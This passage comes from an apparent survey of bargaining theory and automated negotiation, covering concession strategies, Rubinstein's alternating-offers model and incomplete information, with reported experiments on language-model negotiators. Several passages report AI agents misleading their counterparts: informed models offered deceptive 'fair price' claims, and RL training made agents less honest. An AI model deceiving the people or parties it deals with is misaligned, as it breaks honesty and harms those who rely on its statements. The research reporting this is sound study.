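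Removing the incentive to lie about values costs money. Suppose each side reports a value, and they trade if the buyer's is higher. The buyer pays the amount the seller reported, and the seller receives the amount the buyer reported. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, so both may as well be honest. But if the buyer reports 60 and the seller 40, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60, so someone else has to supply the missing 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that every efficient protocol has this problem, because removing the gains from lying costs more, on average, than the trade produces.

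Adding rounds of bargaining does not make an efficient equilibrium possible. If some exchange of offers had one, a mediator could ask both sides for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Lying to the mediator would have the same effect as switching strategies, and neither side gains by switching in equilibrium. The mediation would therefore be an efficient protocol in which both sides report honestly, which the theorem rules out.

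Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) illustrates how much a buyer and a seller can lose when neither knows the other's value. Both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 8⅓ and a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 25. With values of 60 and 40, the bid is 48.3 and the ask is 51.7, so they miss a trade worth 20. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, so on average they lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no protocol does better on average in this case.

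The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values do not overlap, because a fixed price between the ranges is then efficient and gives neither side a reason to lie. The theorem also assumes that each agent plays a best reply, so it does not constrain a developer who builds both agents and programs them to report honestly and trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

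### Conceding by the clock

Many software negotiators neither ask for the other side's payoffs nor try to guess them. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings set out three families of strategies that work this way in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998). An agent can concede as time passes, as some other resource runs low, or in imitation of its opponent. A time-based agent lowers its demand as the deadline approaches, whatever the other agent does. If t is the share of the available time that has passed, the agent demands

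minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 − t^(1/e)).

The maximum is the agent's payoff from its favourite deal, the minimum is the lowest payoff it will accept, and e sets the pace of concession. The result is the agent's aspiration level, the payoff it currently treats as good enough. The agent accepts any offer that reaches this level. Otherwise it proposes the deal whose payoff exceeds the level by the least.

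The table gives A's aspiration level in the six-deal example, with a maximum of 10 and a minimum of 1.

| Share of time passed | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.25 | 9.99 | 7.75 | 5.50 |
| 0.50 | 9.72 | 5.50 | 3.64 |
| 0.75 | 7.86 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| 0.90 | 4.69 | 1.90 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With e = 0.2, A barely moves until the last quarter of the time. With e = 2, it gives up half of its range in the first quarter.

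If both agents use e = 1, they agree on (8, 6) after 37.5 per cent of the time. If B switches to e = 0.2 while A keeps e = 1, they agree on (4, 8) after two thirds of the time, so B gains 2 by conceding more slowly. A has the same incentive. If both use e = 0.2, they agree on (8, 6) again, but only after 82 per cent of the time. With still lower values of e, the agents make nearly all their concessions just before the deadline, and one late message can prevent a deal.

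A time-based agent needs to know only its own payoffs and the deadline. It is easy to exploit, because an opponent that keeps offering (1, 9) until the deadline will get that deal. A can protect itself by raising its minimum to 6, but it then loses every deal that would give it less than 6, even when no better deal is possible.

When the deals form a single line from A's favourite to B's, as they do here, two time-based agents are sure to agree by a shared deadline if some deal meets both minimums. This guarantee no longer holds when a deal covers several issues, because both agents may be willing to accept the same deal while each keeps proposing others.

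### Imitating the other side's concessions

An agent that uses an imitative strategy works out how much the other side's latest offer improved on its previous one, then lowers its own demand by the same amount. It measures the improvement by its own payoffs, so it does not need to know the other side's.

This makes the exchange lopsided when the agent receiving a step gains more than the agent making it loses. Suppose A imitates B, and A opens with (10, 1) and B with (1, 9). B moves to (4, 8), so B loses 1 and A gains 3. A therefore lowers its demand from 10 to 7 and proposes (8, 6). B moves to (6, 7), which gives A another 2, so A lowers its demand to 5 and accepts. Compared with their opening proposals, A has given up 4 and B only 2. An opponent that knows A is an imitator can do this on purpose, by opening with an extreme offer and then making improvements that only slightly reduce its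 own payoff.

An agent that only imitates concessions gives nothing to an opponent that never moves, but it gets nothing either. Two imitators can also wait for each other forever, so imitation alone does not guarantee agreement. Adding a time-based concession schedule as a fallback solves this, but an opponent can again profit by waiting for the deadline.

### MiCRO

MiCRO, whose name stands for "minimal concession in reply to new offers", responds to the number of new offers and ignores their size. The agents take turns, and a MiCRO agent does the following:

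1. Before the talks, it ranks all the deals by its own payoff.
2. On each turn, it counts how many different deals each side has proposed so far. If it has not proposed more than the other side, the next deal on its list becomes due.
3. It accepts the other's latest offer if this is at least as good for it as the worst deal it has proposed or is now due to propose.
4. Otherwise, it proposes the deal that is due. If none is due, or the next one is below its minimum, it repeats an earlier proposal.

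In the six-deal example, suppose both agents use MiCRO and A goes first. They take turns proposing (10, 1), (1, 9), (9, 4), (4, 8), (8, 6) and (6, 7), and A accepts (6, 7) because it is the next deal on A's list. If B goes first, they agree on (8, 6).

If neither of two MiCRO agents is indifferent between any two deals, any agreement they reach is efficient, even though each knows only its own ranking. Suppose they agreed on one deal although another was better for both. The better deal is higher on both lists, so both agents would already have proposed it. Whichever agent proposed it first would have accepted it when the other proposed it, so they would not have gone on to agree on the worse deal.

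Agents that concede without knowing each other's payoffs may fail to agree at all. Suppose a seller and a buyer bargain over whole-dollar prices from $0 to $100. The seller will accept no less than $60, and the buyer will pay up to $80. The seller starts at $100, the buyer starts at $0, and each concedes a dollar at a time. When the seller reaches $60, the buyer is at about $40. The seller has no new offers left, so the buyer stops conceding too, and they lose a trade that would have gained them $20 in total.

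De Jonge (2022), in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, writes that the MiCRO strategy "can hardly be exploited" but cannot exploit weaker opponents either. If an opponent stops making new offers, the MiCRO agent stops conceding, and the negotiation may fail. An opponent that values many deals about equally can still exploit the strategy. It can propose these deals one after another with almost no loss of utility, and each new offer obliges the MiCRO agent to concede again.

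De Jonge says he can prove that MiCRO is optimal in certain types of domains, under mild assumptions about the opponents. MiCRO does no learning and builds no model of its opponent, yet in his experiments it outperformed the top agents from the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 editions of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest between negotiation programs.

This could mean that opponent models are of little use, or that they did not help on these particular test problems. De Jonge argued for the second explanation in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022). In those problems, an agent's payoff from a deal is a weighted sum of separate scores for each issue, a structure he considers far too simple for a benchmark. The victories are therefore weak evidence about negotiations in which the issues interact.

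### Estimating what the other side wants

A model of the opponent can help an agent concede on purpose. When several deals are equally good for the agent, it can propose the one the opponent probably likes best.

One method is Bayesian updating, in which the agent assigns a probability to each set of payoffs the opponent might have and revises these probabilities after each response. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built agents that do this in a game of trading coloured chips. Each agent assumes that the other players accept any trade that makes them better off and refuse the rest. After every response, it rules out the payoffs that are inconsistent with that response under this assumption and rescales the remaining probabilities.

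In a simplified two-player version, each player has ten green and ten red chips and values a green chip at $0.50. The buyer values a red chip at $0.90 and thinks the seller's value for one is equally likely to be $0.10, $0.20 and so on up to $1.00. The buyer's best first offer is 9 green chips for 10 red ones. This offer has a 40 per cent chance of being accepted and would gain the buyer $4.50, so it is worth $1.80 on average. Offering 10 green chips for 7 red ones would succeed 70 per cent of the time but is worth only $0.91 on average.

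If the seller refuses, the buyer rules out every value up to 40 cents. Its best offer is now 10 green chips for 8 red ones, which raises the price of a red chip from 45 cents to 62.5 cents. The buyer concedes because of what it learned, although its program contains no rule about conceding.

The buyer may have learned something false from the seller's refusal. Suppose the seller's value is really $0.30. The seller would have gained $1.50 by accepting the first offer, but gains $2.60 by refusing it and accepting the second. The buyer gains $2.20 instead of $4.50, and has permanently ruled out the seller's true value. The grain-of-truth problem arises again here because the buyer's model leaves out opponents that refuse a good offer to get a better one.

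Another method is to count what changes in the opponent's offers. Suppose a car buyer makes ten offers, each with a colour and a delivery date. In the nine steps from one offer to the next, the date stays the same eight times and the colour only twice. A simple frequency model would give the date a weight of 0.8 and the colour 0.2. It would also assume that the buyer most likes the colour and date that appear most often.

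Modelling an opponent by counting what it offers requires no list of possible payoffs, but it assumes that the opponent starts with its favourites and gives way first on what matters least. A buyer can mislead the model by insisting on a colour it does not care about, then conceding it in return for an earlier delivery. Repeated offers also distort the counts, because an opponent that repeats one proposal while it waits may appear to care strongly about everything in it.

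### People, language models and Bayesian agents in one game

Qian and colleagues used the chip game to compare different kinds of bargainers. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour and had nine turns to trade. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two decided whether to accept it. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random.

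The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three, and paid them according to their gains. They then replayed the games with groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024) and groups of Bayesian agents.

The Bayesian agents gained the most in every version of the game. With two colours, they achieved 74 per cent of the best possible total. Agents with private values should not expect to reach that total, because it assumes a planner who knows everyone's values. GPT-4o did about as well as the people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Prompting the language models to generate several proposals and choose between them made no significant difference.

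The three groups reached these results in different ways. The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. People tended to propose swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips. The language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals lost value overall, but the other players rarely refused. These generous offers were not gradual concessions, in which an agent starts with high demands and lowers them.

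The success of the Bayesian agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they played only against one another and the game's designers had programmed them all to accept trades by the rule their models assumed. The experiment does not show how they would do against a player who refuses a good offer in the hope of a better one.

### Language models with private price limits

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested newer language models in a game closer to a gradual concession protocol. A buyer and a seller had up to six rounds to agree on a price for a cheap item such as a bag of rice. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

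Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each bargained 320 times against a copy of itself. In some negotiations each side knew the other's price limit, and in others it knew only the range the limit was drawn from.

Between 97.5 and 100 per cent of the negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the model and on what each agent knew. Every deal captured the whole surplus, because the price only divided it, so the agents lost at most 2.5 per cent of the available surplus. The four larger models took between 3.7 and 4.8 rounds on average, and Qwen took between 2.3 and 2.8. The offers therefore usually started apart and met after several rounds, as they would under gradual concession. These averages cannot rule out that an agent sometimes took back a concession.

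The high rate of agreement is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem because the ranges of possible seller and buyer limits never overlapped. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 was always acceptable to both. A harder test would use overlapping ranges, where some trades are not worth making and an agent cannot tell whether an opponent is bluffing or has reached its limit.

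When both sides knew both limits, the average price was close to the midpoint. When only one side knew them, that side did worse, getting between 28 and 42 per cent of the surplus, although game theory predicts that it should get most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. The uninformed side opened with an extreme price, and the informed side conceded towards it instead of holding out for a price near the other side's limit.

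The informed agents tried to mislead. In one negotiation, a seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". GPT-5.2 rated the agents' statements on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), where 1 meant misleading but technically true. Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when the other side was uninformed. These scores are less reliable than the prices because GPT-5.2 was also one of the models in the experiment.

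Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents for higher profits. The trained agents got better deals but were less honest. When the buyer and the seller trained together, both bargained more aggressively and did not settle on an even split. Prices moved in the seller's favour, and the two sides together earned less than before training.

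## Alternating offers: agreement driven by the cost of delay

Under the monotonic concession protocol, a deal is worth as much in the fifth round as in the first. In many negotiations, a later deal is worth less. For example, each day of a strike means lost wages and output, and goods can spoil in storage. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied bargainers whose only reason to agree is that delay leaves them worse off.

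Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses it. If player 2 refuses, one period passes and player 2 makes a counter-offer, which player 1 can accept or refuse. They keep taking turns, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts an offer. A player may demand more than it did before, so the protocol does not force either player to concede.

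Each period of delay multiplies a player's payoff by that player's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, half the pie is worth 0.5 now, 0.45 after one period and 0.405 after two. A patient player has a factor close to 1. If the players never agree, both get 0.

### Threats that a player would not carry out

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows that every division of the pie is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Suppose player 1 always insists on 0.7 of the pie and player 2 always insists on 0.3. They agree on that split, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The same argument works for any other split.

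But player 2's threat to refuse anything below 0.3 is not credible. If player 1 offers 0.28, player 2 can take it now or wait a period for 0.3, which is worth only 0.27 now at a discount factor of 0.9, so player 2 would do better to accept. Rubinstein therefore looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach.

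### Deriving the equilibrium

Suppose each player makes the same proposal whenever its turn comes. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it proposes. If player 2 refuses an offer, it gets y one period later, which is worth d2·y now, where d2 is its discount factor. Player 1 should offer exactly that much. Player 2 would refuse less, and there is no reason to give more. The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes, so

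1 − x = d2·y, and 1 − y = d1·x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2·(1 − d1·x), and therefore

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

| Player 1's factor | Player 2's factor | Player 1's share if it proposes first | Player 1's share if player 2 proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.497 |

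Patience matters more than the right to propose first. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 gets most of the pie from a player with a factor of 0.8, whoever proposes first. When both players are equally patient, the advantage of proposing first shrinks as their common factor approaches 1.

### Why nobody concedes step by step

In this equilibrium, player 2 accepts the first offer. The later rounds affect the result only because both players can work out what would happen in them, and player 1 chooses the opening offer accordingly.

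Opening high and then conceding is a mistake in this game. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and player 1 opens by demanding 0.9 of the pie. Player 2 refuses and demands 0.526, and player 1 accepts the remaining 0.474. Because this agreement comes one period late, player 1's share is worth 0.426 to it, while it could have had 0.526 by asking for that at the start.

Real bargainers often move in steps. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises a 2020 study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which buyers and sellers also alternate offers. Sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose during the talks. More patient buyers paid lower prices, as Rubinstein's model predicts. The gradual movement does not fit the model, but in the model players fully know each other's payoffs, and eBay traders do not know each other's limits.

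### Why there is only one equilibrium

The derivation assumed that each player always makes the same proposal, so it leaves open whether more complicated strategies could support another split. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that none can. The proof bounds what a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and then tightens those bounds.

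Suppose two players each have a discount factor of 0.9. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium, and m the least. A responder that refuses becomes the next proposer and gets at most M, so it accepts any offer above 0.9M. The current proposer therefore gets at least 1 − 0.9M. The responder also gets at least m next period if it refuses, so it rejects any offer below 0.9m, and the current proposer gets at most 1 − 0.9m.

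No one can get more than the whole pie, so M is at most 1. That makes m at least 0.1, which makes M at most 0.91. Then m is at least 0.181, and M is at most 0.837. Repeating these steps makes both bounds converge to 0.526, so every equilibrium gives the proposer that share. With unequal discount factors, the same argument leads to the formula above.

The same numbers can be used to solve the game when it has a known deadline. With one round, the proposer takes everything. With two rounds, the first proposer gets only 0.1, because the other player could refuse and take everything in the last round. With three rounds, the first proposer gets 0.91. Even a distant deadline affects the split. The first proposer gets 0.34 in a ten-round game and 0.69 in an eleven-round game, because the extra round changes who makes the final offer.

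The proof also shows roughly how much reasoning the equilibrium requires. Each step adds another layer to what one player expects the other to expect. With a discount factor of 0.9, it takes 37 steps to bring a limit within 0.01 of the equilibrium share, and with a factor of 0.99 it takes 389. Patient players therefore need a longer chain of reasoning to work out why they should split the pie almost equally.

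Crawford (2013), in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, calls the uniqueness of the equilibrium "a fragile result". It can fail if the players divide a dollar in whole cents. When both discount factors are above 0.99, waiting one period costs a player less than a cent, so a player gains by refusing an offer that is one cent too low. Any split that both players expect can then be an equilibrium. Uniqueness also fails with three or more players.

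### The six-deal problem

In the six-deal example, the players can use lotteries between adjacent deals to reach every point on the line between (9, 4) and (8, 6), and likewise for the other adjacent pairs. As before, each player offers the other exactly what the other could get by refusing and proposing a period later.

At a common discount factor of 0.9, A proposes (8.15, 5.70), a lottery with a 15 per cent chance of (9, 4) and an 85 per cent chance of (8, 6). If B proposed, it would choose (7.34, 6.33), a lottery between (8, 6) and (6, 7). B accepts A's offer because 5.70 is 0.9 times the 6.33 B would get from its own proposal, and A would accept B's because 7.34 is 0.9 times the 8.15 A would get from its own.

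| Common factor | Result if A proposes first | Result if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (8.33, 5.33) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| 0.9 | (8.15, 5.70) | (7.34, 6.33) |
| 0.99 | (8.01, 5.97) | (7.93, 6.03) |

Both results approach (8, 6), the Nash bargaining solution, as the discount factor approaches 1. In each row, A's payoff when B proposes equals the discount factor times A's payoff when A proposes. B's payoff is reduced by the same factor when A proposes, so the two proposals have the same Nash product, which is about 46.5 in the row for 0.9. The proposals lie on either side of the point with the largest product, and the gap between them closes as the factor approaches 1, so both must converge to that point.

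Without lotteries, the six deals are too far apart for a unique prediction. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.95 and expect to agree on (4, 8). If A proposes (6, 7) instead, B refuses, because 8 next period is worth 7.6 now, so A gains nothing by asking for more. If B asks for more by proposing (1, 9), A refuses as well, because 4 next period is worth 3.8 now. The same reasoning holds for every deal whenever the common discount factor is above 0.9, so any of the six can be the equilibrium.

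### Delay, breakdown and the disagreement point

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared bargainers who agree because they are impatient, as in Rubinstein's game, with bargainers who agree because they fear the talks will break down. In the second case, delay itself does not make an agreement less valuable, but after each refusal the talks end permanently with a fixed probability p. The probability of continuing, 1 − p, then acts as the discount factor.

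In both versions, the unique equilibrium approaches a Nash bargaining solution as the loss from one more refusal becomes negligible. When impatience drives agreement, the disagreement point consists of the payoffs from disagreeing forever, and payoffs must measure attitudes to delay. When the risk of breakdown drives agreement, the disagreement point consists of the payoffs after a breakdown, and payoffs must measure attitudes to risk.

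Suppose that in the six-deal problem, B would get 4 from another partner if talks broke down, and A would get 0. If fear of breakdown drives agreement, we subtract 4 from B's payoffs before multiplying the two players' payoffs. The product is 16 at (8, 6), 18 at (6, 7) and 16 at (4, 8), so the players agree on (6, 7). If talks never break down and only impatience drives agreement, B never receives the 4, so the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Players who are only slightly impatient then agree on a deal close to (8, 6).

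B might also be free to leave for the other partner right after refusing an offer. According to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, this makes no difference if leaving is worth less than B expects from bargaining. B would rather stay for 6 than leave for 4, so a threat to leave is not credible. If the other partner offered 6.5, A would have to match it, leaving A with 7. Shaked found several equilibria when a player can instead leave immediately after the other refuses its offer, as a caller can by hanging up. A player's claim that its offer is final may then be credible.

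Unequal patience changes the limit as well. If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 per week and player 2 has 0.8, player 1 gets 0.714 of the pie when it moves first and offers are a week apart. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of moving first disappears and player 1's share falls to 0.679, which is still above one half because player 1 is more patient. This limit is a weighted Nash solution, which gives more weight to the gain of the more patient player.

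### Efficiency, security and the knowledge required

Rubinstein's equilibrium is efficient because the players divide the whole pie without delay. This result depends on the form of the delay cost. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount each period instead of a fraction of their payoff. If player 1 proposes first and has an even slightly lower cost, it gets the whole pie. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria. Binmore and colleagues point out that when this common cost is at most a third of the pie, some of these equilibria involve rejected offers and delay, even though both players have complete information.

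Players may already be in a repeated game while they negotiate. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let a separate game determine the payoffs in each period without agreement, and showed that several perfect equilibria can exist. Rubinstein's uniqueness theorem therefore does not cover two players who negotiate a contract between rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

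The equilibrium strategy does less well on security. When the players divide a pie, either can refuse every offer, so neither can guarantee itself more than 0, which Rubinstein's strategy trivially achieves. In the six-deal problem, A can guarantee itself 0.9 when it goes first by accepting whatever B proposes in the second period, since even the worst deal gives A 1, or 0.9 after one period's delay. But A's equilibrium strategy refuses anything below 7.34. If B demands (6, 7) forever and refuses everything else, both get 0, as they would if A followed Zeuthen's rule strictly.

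To play the equilibrium, an agent has to know:

- what every deal is worth to both players;
- both discount factors, or the risk of breakdown and the payoffs after it;
- who proposes when, and whether there is a deadline;
- that the other player will respond optimally at every point, and expects the same in return.

A mistake about any of these can lead to a refused offer and a costly delay, so efficiency is not guaranteed when agents have different beliefs.

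### Tests with learning agents

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained agents in Rubinstein's open-ended game and compared their split with his formula. The closest is a study of shorter games by Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*. Their agents used a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well on average as the best single strategy chosen with hindsight. After each round, each agent learned how all of its strategies would have done against the other agent's current strategy.

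In the one-round game, a firm offers a worker a share of 1, and the worker accepts or refuses. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the worker accepts any offer and gets nothing. The learners never settled on this equilibrium. The worker ended up with between 0.05 and 0.8, depending on the learners' settings and starting strategies. Kamp and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches some Nash equilibrium in this game, but the proof does not determine which one.

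They then added a second round in which the worker could make a counter-offer, and used discount factors of 0.1, 0.55 and 0.9. Offers came in steps of 0.2. The learners again reached approximate Nash equilibria, but different starting strategies led to different splits. Some of these equilibria relied on threats that would have left the firm worse off if carried out, such as refusing a counter-offer that gave it a small share. If the worker accepts the first offer, the firm never has to carry out the threat, so the threat doesn't lower its payoff and the algorithm gets little feedback that would remove it.

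Earlier experiments also found that learners do not reliably match the theory. Xu, Zhou and Jin (2023), in *Policy Updating Methods of Q Learning for Two Player Bargaining Game*, trained agents against each other with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action. The gap between their agreements and the theoretical ones varied with the discount factors. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes an experiment with a discount factor of 0.9 in which the proposer could offer only an equal split or a split that kept 0.9 for itself. The agents at first tended to demand 0.9, then shifted towards the equal split, which the other player was more likely to accept. This is a poor test of the theory because the agents could not offer Rubinstein's split of 0.526 and 0.474.

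People do not start at the equilibrium either. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Players adjusted their opening proposals in response to the previous agreement and tended to refuse offers they considered unfair.

Language models have played similar games, but most of the results don't measure the distance from Rubinstein's split. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games that models and people play through written messages, includes a bargaining game with alternating offers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) explains that each player in this game has its own discount factor, which the instructions present as inflation. People did considerably worse than the models in one of the two roles and significantly better in the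 other.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two language models bargain 30 times under each set of rules. Under a structured alternating-offers protocol, every negotiation ended in agreement, compared with about 97 and 93 per cent in free conversation. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the models found the equilibrium, since they could agree on almost any split.

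The timing of agreement allows a more direct comparison with theory. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining with private information. The equilibrium predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the language models took 2.98. They recognised the structure of the problem but relied on rules of thumb, and some kept haggling over the price after an early offer had largely settled the quantity. This game is harder than Rubinstein's, so the result does not show how the models would do with full information.

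*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) also provides indirect evidence about the backward reasoning that the equilibrium requires. Affonso had 25 models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who reasons backwards from the last round defects from the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, as if it had taken only the first step of this reasoning. Affonso notes that the pattern also fits a player who builds trust to exploit it at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

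A developer can avoid the problem by calculating the equilibrium in ordinary code. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that does this. Its program chooses the offer using Rubinstein's formula, or by working backwards from the deadline if there is one, and a language model writes only the accompanying message. The agent makes the right offer to an opponent that follows the same theory, but an opponent that has learned to refuse anything below an equal split can reject that offer and delay agreement by a round.

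## Alternating offers when the agents' beliefs differ

Rubinstein's players agree at once because each can calculate the least the other will accept. When they cannot calculate this, the length of the delay depends on what they are unsure of or disagree about. This may be what a deal is worth to the other side, whether the other side will ever give way, or which side has more bargaining power.

### A seller that does not know the buyer's value

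Suppose a seller has an item it has no use for, and a buyer values the item at either 100 or 40. The buyer knows which, but the seller only believes that the value is 100 with probability 0.6. Only the seller makes offers, one price per period with no deadline, and both have a discount factor of 0.9.

If the seller could commit to a price of 100, it would sell with probability 0.6 and expect revenue of 60. Without a commitment, this plan fails. If a high-value buyer would pay 100, a refusal would show that the buyer's value is 40, and the seller would then cut its price to 40. A high-value buyer that foresees the cut would rather wait than pay 100, because a gain of 60 next period is worth 54 now. It therefore accepts a first price of at most 46.

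In equilibrium, the seller asks for 46 and, if the buyer refuses, for 40 a period later. A high-value buyer accepts the first price and a low-value buyer the second. Economists call this screening, because the falling prices separate the buyers by value. The seller does concede step by step, but it gains little from starting high. It expects 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 40 = 42, compared with 40 from asking for 40 at the start.

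More frequent offers reduce even this gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first price is 40.6 and the seller expects 40.2. This pattern is an instance of the Coase conjecture, which holds that as the time between offers shrinks, the seller sells almost immediately, at a price close to the lowest value the buyer might have.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) summarises the conjecture's conditions. The buyer must know the seller's value, and every value the buyer might have must be higher than the seller's. (The second condition also puts the example outside the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which requires the buyer's and seller's ranges of values to overlap.) There can be many equilibria if the lowest possible buyer value is no higher than the seller's, or if the buyer can make offers too.

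This problem arises because the seller has to interpret the buyer's offers. Suppose the seller takes any unexpectedly low offer as a sign that the buyer's value is 100. The buyer then gains nothing by offering less than the seller expects, so many different prices can persist. In *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020) note that when both sides have private information, such pessimistic interpretations often leave too many equilibria for a useful prediction. According to lecture slides from Northwestern University (2023), Rubinstein-style models with incomplete information either make no robust prediction or depend on extra restrictions, such as a specific protocol.

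Delay can also return if the buyer must learn its own value during the talks, as an investor does when it studies a start-up. Duraj (2020), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, lets the buyer learn privately, at a cost, and show the seller evidence of what it learned. In the equilibria he focuses on, a buyer with bad news shows it immediately. Buyers that stay silent therefore have higher values on average, which offsets the usual inference that a buyer who refuses an offer has a low value. The seller then has less reason to cut its price, and a wide range of delays is possible even when offers are frequent.

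### An opponent that may never lower its demand

Roger Myerson recast the seller's problem in a 1991 textbook by replacing the low-value buyer with an obstinate one that always demands the same share. He showed that when offers are frequent, an agent known not to be obstinate grants this share almost at once to an opponent that might be. Abreu and Gul extended the idea to two agents, each of which might be obstinate.

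In their model, an obstinate agent always makes the same demand, accepts any offer that gives it at least that much, and refuses all others. A flexible agent cares only about its payoff, but it can imitate an obstinate one. If it changes its demand, it reveals that it is flexible, and by Myerson's argument it then has to accept the other's terms almost immediately. After the opening demands, a flexible agent's only real decision is therefore how long to hold out before accepting the other's demand. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

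Suppose each agent demands 0.6 of the pie and discounts payoffs continuously at 10 per cent per unit of time. An agent that concedes gets 0.4, and its opponent gets 0.6. Neither can plan to concede at a predictable moment, because the other would wait for it. Each must instead concede at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer.

If agent 1 waits for a short time dt, it loses interest of 0.1 × 0.4 × dt on the 0.4 it could have taken. In return it has a chance of λ₂ × dt that agent 2 concedes, which would give it 0.2 more. The loss and the expected gain are equal when 0.2 × λ₂ = 0.04, so agent 2's concession rate λ₂ is 0.2. With interest rates r₁ and r₂ and demands α₁ and α₂, the general formula is

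λ₂ = r₁ × (1 − α₂) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Swapping the subscripts gives agent 1's rate, which is also 0.2 here.

The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. At a concession rate of 0.2, the probability that an agent has not conceded by time t is e^(−0.2t). Once this falls to the prior probability that the agent is obstinate, every flexible version of it would have conceded. If the prior probability is 0.01 for agent 1 and 0.05 for agent 2, and neither has conceded, agent 1 would be certain that agent 2 is obstinate at time 15.0, while agent 2 would not be certain about agent 1 until time 23.0.

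In equilibrium the two times must coincide. Otherwise a flexible agent 1 would give up at time 15, when there was no chance left that agent 2 would concede. Agent 2 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so agent 1 would no longer have a reason to wait. Agent 1 avoids this by conceding at the start with probability 0.8. If it does not concede then, the probability that it is obstinate rises from 0.01 to 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, the same as for agent 2.

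| Time | Probability that agent 1 is obstinate | Probability that agent 2 is obstinate | Probability of no agreement yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Just after the start | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 |

A flexible agent 1 expects 0.4, since conceding at once is one of its best strategies. A flexible agent 2 expects 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Agent 2 does better only because it is more likely to be obstinate.

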